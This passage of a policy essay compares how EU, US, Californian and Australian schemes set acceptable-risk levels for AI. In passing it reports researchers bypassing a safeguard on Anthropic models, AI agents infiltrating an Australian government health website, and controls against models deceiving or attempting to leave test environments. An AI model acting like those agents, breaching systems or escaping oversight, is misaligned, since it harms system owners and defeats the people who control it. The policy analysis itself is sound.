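Risks to fundamental rights are harder to quantify. If a recruitment tool shortlists 50 per cent of qualified men and 46 per cent of equally qualified women, engineers can measure the gap and estimate how much accuracy they would lose by closing it. As with the heater limit, whether that gap is acceptable isn't a technical question. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

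The committee has good reasons not to set one number for every high-risk AI system. These systems range from exam software to parts of lifts, and a missed emergency is a very different failure from an unfair mark. But the committee could set minimum levels for particular uses, or require every provider to publish its criteria so that buyers could compare them. Sector committees have managed similar problems. UL, for example, set different tests for a stove's walls and its glass door.

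The draft may also have trouble with the Commission's own review. Before citing a standard, officials will use a checklist to assess whether its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and its tests are reproducible. It is easy to verify that a provider has documented a criterion but much harder to check whether the choice of criterion is arbitrary, since two competent companies could follow the same process and choose levels ten times apart.

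The standard is still a draft. The Serbian standards institute lists a 12-week ballot on it that opened on 7 May 2026 (ISS, 2026), and the German public could comment until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The committee could still add limits, but if members approve the draft at the enquiry and skip the formal vote, any further limits will have to wait for the next edition.

### Who should make the value judgement

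Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, warned that the Commission's proposal would hand important public decisions to technical committees. They based this warning partly on the history of medical devices, which EU law also required manufacturers to make safe "as far as possible".

In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. A later version ruled out economic considerations. But a manufacturer can almost always add another safety measure, so it needs a point at which to stop. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where that point was, and one source of professional advice told companies to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers came to cite the "state of the art" to show that they had done enough.

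Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this reasoning was circular, because standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art but also help to define it. They predicted that AI companies would treat common industry practice as sufficient. Their example was Google, which was reportedly raising the level of AI risk it would accept in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. If several leading companies do the same, industry practice becomes riskier even though nothing about the people exposed to the risk has changed.

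The 2026 draft supports their prediction. It tells providers to take account of the state of the art, which it defines as currently and generally accepted good practice. In the hospital example, if most systems on the market miss one emergency in 1,000, a provider could argue that this is good practice even if a safer design exists. This could lead to a lowest-common-denominator outcome even if nobody voted for it.

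They preferred the test of reasonableness that courts use in negligence cases, which weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it and any loss of usefulness. To favour caution, they suggested a British rule under which a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject a €1 million measure that would prevent €400,000 of expected harm. If regulators treated costs of up to three times the benefit as proportionate, the limit would be €1.2 million and the company would have to adopt the measure.

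Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged the weakness of this approach: companies would do the weighing and have a financial reason to resolve doubts in their own favour. A strict phrase such as "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed involving affected people and having a public regulator issue guidance on acceptable risk. They doubted that standards bodies, whose members mostly come from industry and know little about human rights, had the legitimacy to decide alone.

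JTC 21 has so far avoided the decision that worried critics, but its draft leaves that decision to the provider, which has even less claim to speak for the public. The committee at least includes consumer and labour representatives and puts its drafts out for public comment, whereas a provider's management can set its criteria in private.

Numerical thresholds also raise a constitutional problem, because under case law dating back to *Meroni* in 1958, EU institutions cannot freely delegate broad policy choices to outside bodies. The AI Act extends harmonised standards to fundamental rights, where judgements about acceptable risk are more openly political. If JTC 21 decided how much discrimination was acceptable, opponents could argue that the Commission had unlawfully given a private body the power to make law. Omitting a numerical threshold reduces that legal risk for the committee, but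 also makes the standard less useful for holding providers to account.

If the Commission set minimum requirements itself, as Congress did for dressers, JTC 21 would only have to write the tests. Otherwise the main public check will come after the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can then object that the standard does not fully satisfy the act, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Neither Parliament nor a member state can veto the standard. If the standard set no limit, an objector would have to show that it falls short of the act even though the act sets no limit either.

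## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must assess and reduce the risk, but the act sets no acceptable level for the remaining risk. The code of practice fills the gap until harmonised standards for these models arrive, in August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

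The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with acceptable risk, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

### Who wrote it and who approved it

The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. They ran four working groups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 other participants, plus representatives of member states and observers. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* dates the three public drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final version, due in May, came out on 10 July.

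| Step | Consensus body under ANSI's rules | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Usually a task group of committee members | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Comments | Committee members and the public | Working group meetings, a survey and separate workshops for model providers |
| Objections | The organisation must try to resolve them and reply in writing | The chairs decide what to use |
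| Decision | Members vote, and no interest category should hold more than a third of the seats | Participants have no vote |
| Approval | ANSI checks the procedure | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judge whether the code is adequate |
| Revision | Normally within five years | The AI Office, part of the Commission, reviews the code at least every two years |

Participants did not vote on the code, so packing a meeting, as the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*, would have achieved nothing. Producers couldn't block a text that everyone else supported. But consumer groups and academics had no votes either, and the chairs could set aside an objection without telling the objector why. Influence depended on persuading a few chairs, which favours companies that can pay staff to write detailed comments and attend extra meetings.

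The chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback they had accepted might not survive into the final code. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants 19 days to respond, until 30 March, whereas national bodies get twelve weeks for an ISO enquiry draft. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some people who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others out.

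The final version appeared more than three months later, with no further public draft in between. ANSI's rules would have required such a draft for any substantive change.

### Which risks a company must consider

The clearest retreat between drafts concerned discrimination. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. The digital rights group CDT complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft had moved discrimination and threats to privacy to a list of optional risks. That same month, members of the European Parliament urged Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to reject the code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025).

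CDT attributed the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. A recruitment model can discriminate without being especially capable. The chairs took a similar view of the act in their closing statement, so the law may explain this change at least as well as lobbying does.

The final version keeps a shorter list of risks that every covered signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides whether its model poses them. Companies therefore no longer have to address discrimination if they conclude that their model does not pose that risk.

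### What the final text requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. It requires a company to write a safety framework and follow it. The framework's rules for accepting risk work as follows:

- For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. For risks outside the compulsory list, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.
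- It describes the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.
- It justifies how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
- It adds a safety margin for weak tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment.
- It proceeds with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

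The numbers the code sets are deadlines. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it and review the framework at least once a year. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory has two days to report that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health.

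The code has no such figure for risk. A company may estimate a risk as a probability and a sum in euros, or simply as "moderate". The code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin without specifying its size.

Suppose two developers both require stronger safeguards once a model solves half the problems in a laboratory troubleshooting test, and each has a model that solves 42 per cent. One developer adds five percentage points in case its testers missed some of the model's abilities and another five for improvements after release. This raises the score to 52, so the developer must apply the stronger safeguards. The other adds only three points in total, which gives 45, so it does not have to. ASME's boiler margin of 5 also involved judgement, but every manufacturer had to use it and an inspector could check the result.

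The code is stricter than a voluntary framework in some ways. If a company moves a tier after its model has crossed it, the company must record the change and the reasons for it, and send the new version to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The required tests must also be at least "state-of-the-art", so when one developer introduces a better test, the AI Office can ask the others why they don't use it.

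The code exempts companies from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing the weaker model. But a single developer, even one that never signed the code, can lift those requirements for every less capable model by making a powerful one available for download.

### Too close to the companies, or too hard on them

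Corporate Europe Observatory, which also complained about JTC 21, published a report on the code with LobbyControl in April 2025. The two groups claimed that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). They said Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access. In June, Corporate Europe Observatory prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end.

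The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "provider workshops" among the ways the chairs gathered feedback, so providers did have meetings of their own. There was good reason for these meetings, since only the providers knew how they tested and secured their models. Showing that the meetings changed the text is harder, because it would require comparing what companies asked for with what the chairs altered, and ruling out other causes such as the legal argument over discrimination.

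In their closing statement, the chairs said that the safety chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts over several rounds, and had required "difficult trade-offs". They called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but didn't answer the charge directly. The Commission accurately describes the code as the work of independent experts in a process open to many stakeholders, but this doesn't address whether some stakeholders were heard more than others.

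Companies complained that the code was too strict. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Businesses also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the act, but it refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

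Meta's refusal to sign the final version suggests that the chairs didn't simply give the most reluctant company what it wanted, though complaints from both sides don't prove that they found the right balance.

Providers had no votes, but they had bargaining power because the Commission would have been embarrassed if none of them signed the code. Unlike a toy manufacturer that ignores a voluntary limit, though, a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the act's duties. The act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The chairs could therefore ask for more than the least willing company would accept, as long as most of the important providers still found signing easier than proving compliance on their own.

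### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign, and the list includes no major Chinese developer.

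The chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to no more than 15 companies, so at least six of the 21 signatories probably accepted duties that don't affect them. The number of signatories that develop the most advanced models is more useful than the total. Most of the leading American developers signed, but there are important omissions, namely Meta and Chinese companies that offer powerful models for download.

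According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version. A company that objects to a stricter code can therefore refuse to sign it but cannot block it for the others. If the AI Office wanted to add a numerical risk threshold, it would have to choose a number that most leading developers would accept, or be willing to lose some of them as signatories.

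### How developers have set their own tiers

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's safety measures with what companies already did. The two overlap considerably on risk tiers because several leading developers were already using capability thresholds when the chairs wrote the code, though those thresholds may not have been measurable.

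The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared AI companies' frameworks dated between April and September 2025 with the code's rules on acceptable risk. It found that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't clearly connect their thresholds to particular tests or scores. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. Keeping such a list secret is reasonable, but it prevents the public from checking whether a model has crossed the threshold.

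Only xAI had set numerical limits for its main risks. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are easy to measure, but the Institute found that xAI hadn't tied them to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, somebody who asked 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Repeated attempts aren't independent in practice, but the example shows why a limit needs to account for how an attacker would behave.

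Meta's framework included a tier at which the company would stop development, although Meta refused to sign the code. The Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

These documents show where companies started, but they don't establish current compliance, because companies have since replaced several of them and the AI Office may hold versions the public can't read. For example, the code requires Anthropic to define tiers for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's main safety policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026. If Anthropic is complying, those tiers must be in another document. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has publicly explained how its practices fit the code.

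The AI Office chairs a taskforce in which it and the code's signatories discuss what the code means. In July 2026 they considered clauses that let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. That is stricter than letting each company decide when to use them, but "exceptional" still needs a definition. ASME learned from the Hydrolevel case that who interprets a rule can matter as much as who writes it, and in the taskforce the regulator and the companies it regulates both interpret the code.

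### Since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts now supports its work, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier, and had also wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

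The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

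In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such requests for information are an early step that usually comes before any formal proceedings. The Commission did not decide in any of the reported actions whether a company's criteria for accepting risk were too lenient.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's requirement that companies assign four internal roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Clear responsibility would have helped at Macondo, where several companies mismanaged the same well. The advice doesn't specify how much risk the responsible manager should accept.

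Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office is enforcing rules using definitions that providers partly set. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them.

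Disclosure would let outsiders see that one developer's margin was ten points and another's three. The AI Office could also use its own evaluation to show that a model had scored 55 on a company's test when the company had reported 45. It would find it much harder to prove that a company that set a tier at 50 should have set it at 40.

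## American plans for private bodies to set and check frontier AI standards

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the main American plans for common limits on frontier AI rely on private bodies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one such body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would test the most capable models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

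A month earlier, the government had intervened without any such system. According to TechCentral, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on two new Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon bypassed a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same things. It still had to disable both models worldwide and spent about two weeks negotiating their return. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid similar treatment.

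Before the June orders, developers could release a model when they judged it ready. Afterward they risked a sudden order, which made a body with published tests more attractive. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's proposal almost immediately. Bargaining theory predicts this response when producers' alternative to an agreement gets worse, but Hassabis had been building support for months, so the June orders cannot explain all of it.

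### Which models to test, and what counts as a pass

The proposed body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would be "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not people could download it. Models below it, including those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States.

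Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep the questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every three months, far quicker than ANSI's five-year cycle.

The proposal explains how the body would decide which models to test, but gives no pass mark. Suppose a model scores 85 on a benchmark where 80 counts as frontier, then succeeds in 3 of 10 simulated cyberattacks. Under the proposal, the body should test this model, but it would have no rule for deciding whether three successes should stop the model's release. That decision depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and the developers paying for the tests would have a large financial interest in it.

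The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets no minimum. A developer could share its model two days before release and still comply with the wording, which would leave testers little time to repeat an attack or ask for changes.

### How FINRA works

Congress extended self-regulation to stockbrokers in 1938, partly to avoid expanding the federal Securities and Exchange Commission at public expense. FINRA, formed in 2007 by the merger of two older bodies, is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that it is funded by the industry and makes and enforces rules for its own members. *Securities Regulation* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that FINRA oversees more than 3,300 firms.

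Every firm that sells securities to the American public must register with FINRA and follow its rules, which need the SEC's approval. In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets, Securities, and Investment*, Cook (2017), then FINRA's chief executive, said the SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules, hear appeals against FINRA's penalties, inspect its work and order corrections.

The SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in the three fiscal years to 2023. GAO found that these inspections and two other reviews covered all ten areas Congress listed, including conflicts of interest. GAO examined what the SEC looked at, so its report is good evidence that the SEC supervises FINRA but little evidence of how well investors fare.

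FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 reserved for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. But public governors hold only half the seats, so a vote could tie at 11 each if the chief executive sided with the industry. The industry's 10 seats are 45 per cent of the board, more than the one-third that ANSI normally allows one interest category on a safety committee.

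Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the public governors, so investors have no vote. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker, but past relationships are allowed. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley.

### What the proposal keeps from FINRA

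Hassabis would keep FINRA's industry funding, federal oversight and outside board members. In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview with Axios, he went further and envisaged an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

This board could be more independent than FINRA's, depending on how the body defined independence. Suppose a professor owns no shares in any AI company, but a developer gives her laboratory $2 million of computing time a year. She would count as independent under a rule that only barred owning shares. FINRA's rule against material business relationships, applied to AI developers, would probably exclude her.

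The essay does not specify which agency would oversee the body, whether that agency would approve the pass marks, or where a developer could appeal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC, with help from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The SEC has long supervised a self-regulator, but it has no experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

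A body for frontier AI would also depend more on each member than FINRA does. If 3,300 firms paid FINRA equal fees, losing one would cut that income by 0.03 per cent. If five developers funded the new body equally, losing one would cut its income by 20 per cent and end its access to that developer's models. Developers could leave and keep selling models as long as the scheme remained voluntary, whereas FINRA's firms must stay members to sell to the public.

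### Has FINRA been strict enough?

FINRA has compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, but it has still faced complaints that it is too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. For example, if compliance cost a firm $10 million a year and breaking the rules carried a one-in-four chance each year of a $15 million fine, the fines would average $3.75 million a year, so the firm would save money by breaking the rules.

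SLCG Economic Consulting studied how FINRA used a new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it worked from public records of complaints and disciplinary action.

The two examples suggest that federal supervision doesn't remove the influence of the firms that fund a regulator, though neither shows that a government agency would have been stricter. Fines might be less of a problem for an AI body, because its main penalty would be to block a release, which could cost a developer far more than a fine. But the body might be more reluctant to impose such a severe penalty on one of its few funders.

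### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a standards body with federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without federal oversight.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing the body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. About a week later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier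 AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

One unreliable report claims that the Authority has already launched. The better-sourced accounts describe only a plan, and they rely on The Information's unnamed sources.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal supervisor | SEC | Yes, agency not named | None |
| Funding | Fees from firms, among other sources | Mostly industry | Not reported |
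| Board | 11 public, 10 industry, chief executive | Independent majority | Not reported |
| Who must take part | Every firm selling securities to the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Not reported |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion, with appeals to the SEC | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

Stan reports that the Authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The Authority would therefore do more than the Frontier Model Forum, which all three companies already belong to. Certifying auditors could be its most useful function, because developers would have fewer lenient auditors to choose from.

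Nobody has reported which other companies could join, who would vote, or who would define "frontier". If the Authority followed Hassabis's proposal, it would write the definition itself. Three developers could then decide which of their competitors' models needed testing, unless independent members outvoted them.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a member has spent $1 billion training a model, the model fails a test, and fixing the problem would take three months. The Authority could expel the member, but without a law or a binding contract it could not stop the release. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made much the same point in TechCentral about voluntary schemes in general: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed out that international banking standards worked because countries and banks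 that ignored them faced real penalties.

Voluntary standards have sometimes worked because somebody else enforced them, as insurers and building codes did for woodstoves. Large customers could similarly refuse to buy a model that had not passed the Authority's tests. But a bank buying a model mainly cares whether it is safe for the bank, and has less reason to ask whether it could help a stranger attack a power station.

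### A safety body or a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect.

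Gomez runs a competitor, so he has a commercial reason to object, but the concern is reasonable. As with toy certification, the fixed cost of testing would burden small developers most. The leading companies could unintentionally raise their rivals' costs by choosing tests that suit their own staff and equipment.

Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a place on the board. The exemption helps less if the threshold doesn't rise as models improve. Thirty companies might reach a level in 2027 that only three reached in 2026, which is why he wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly.

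Antitrust law is more likely to allow shared tests than a coordinated slowdown, which the body in Hassabis's plan could arrange if the danger seemed serious enough. Competitors often agree on how to test a product. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier legally, because customers lose something and the companies may avoid expensive competition. Even if a slowdown were good for safety, a court would want to know why competitors had agreed to it.

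The 2004 act that protects standards organisations would offer only limited help, because it doesn't cover the companies that take part. An authority controlled by three developers would also struggle to meet the act's balance requirement, and a slowdown may not count as developing a standard.

Federal oversight would have given the AI companies better protection against antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a broker sue after the exchange made its members cut their private wires to his firm without explaining why. No federal regulator had the power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Without a federal supervisor, the AI companies would probably lose this defence.

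Congress could exempt some cooperation among AI developers from antitrust law, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has expressed doubts about antitrust exemptions. A narrow exemption might cover shared testing and incident reports while leaving any decision to slow AI development to a public official. Developers could then exchange the information they need for safety without agreeing on when to compete.

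### Would a federal agency be better?

Amodei would prefer a federal regulator that could block model releases from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) therefore compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

An agency with legal powers would not need developers' consent, and a developer could not escape its decisions by resigning. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought a voluntary start might be pragmatic but told Kahn's newsletter that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

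David Sacks, who previously advised President Trump on AI, favoured a self-regulatory body over direct federal regulation. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to begin work before the end of 2026, and Congress would probably take longer to create an agency. An agency could also have too few engineers, as the offshore drilling regulator did, or struggle to update its limits, as OSHA has. Anthropic can prefer an agency and help build a private body while no agency exists, without contradicting itself.

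Neither choice would protect developers from every sudden government order. TechCentral notes that a standards body would leave the government's export-control powers in place. The government could therefore still ban a model that had passed every test. Neither body could easily make Chinese developers submit models that they don't sell in the United States. Nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it for download.

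Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose dividing the work between several organisations. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, and institutions experienced in security or civil rights would carry out the tests. They compare evaluators paid by the developers they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated.

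This would make it harder for a developer to influence the definition of "safe" by threatening to withdraw its money. Somebody else would have to provide enough funding, though, and Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a funder. A poorly funded AI committee could come to depend on companies for evidence, as ACGIH's committee did.

Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to sign a single agreement that commits both money and access to their models for several years, including models used only internally. Without such an agreement, evaluators can test only what a company lets them see. Nguyen's group would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and would treat early test results as provisional because the science is immature. Hassabis's board would include the US government but, as TechCentral points out, would have no seat for African countries that use frontier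 AI but don't build it.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement with individual companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but has no legal force.

CNA reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and that the White House then announced the following milestones:

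- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same date, it should announce a process for controls that monitor whether its models are aligned in critical areas and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

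These dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise to behave responsibly. For example, a company that has no auditor on 1 January has missed a milestone. But the dates apply to procedures, and the announcement sets no common level of risk or performance.

Each company also sets its own standards. One might require staff to investigate every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, while another might require them to investigate only successful attempts. If a model made 200 attempts and succeeded twice, the first company would investigate 200 cases and the second would investigate two, but both could report that they followed their own standard.

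Companies may hire their auditors a month before they must finish writing the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Auditors could use that month to improve the standards, but a company could also write standards it already knows it can meet. The Standards Authority might eventually help by certifying auditors and giving them common criteria, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls before or around the Authority's earliest planned launch.

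### California's private verifiers

California has considered using private organisations to check AI companies since 2025, when State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill SB 813. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would certify AI models. Each organisation would propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the attorney general would decide whether its plan was good enough. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

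That protection would give developers a reason to volunteer. If a developer expected lawsuits to cost $50 million a year and certification halved that, a certificate would save it $25 million a year. The protection would also give developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If one organisation approved 90 per cent of applicants and another 60 per cent, most developers would choose the first unless courts or customers valued the second one's certificate more.

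A later version of the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, which could have given the public more control over private certifiers. The version signed in September 2026 created a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, so developers decide whether to seek verification. They will presumably pay for it, as manufacturers pay laboratories to test their products.

Verification can still be useful when the developer pays for it. Boiler owners paid for their inspections through insurance premiums, but their insurers lost money when boilers failed. An AI verifier that collects a fee and bears none of the losses has less reason to be strict. The state could reduce this problem by setting minimum criteria, assigning verifiers to developers or making verifiers share the liability for models they wrongly approve.

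SB 53, California's frontier AI law, already gives private standards some influence. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify which practices the developer must adopt or require that they come from a balanced committee.

If the Standards Authority published a threshold, developers might have to explain how their frameworks dealt with it, even though no government had approved it. This would bind developers less than incorporation by reference, because a developer could describe its own approach and adopt a looser threshold. But California could penalise a developer that wrote the Authority's threshold into its framework and then failed to follow that framework.

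### Australia plans statutory standards

Australia has announced a plan that relies less on developers' consent. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government said on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice.

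The announcement followed a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. They would also have to allow independent evaluations, so evaluators would no longer depend on developers choosing to give them access.

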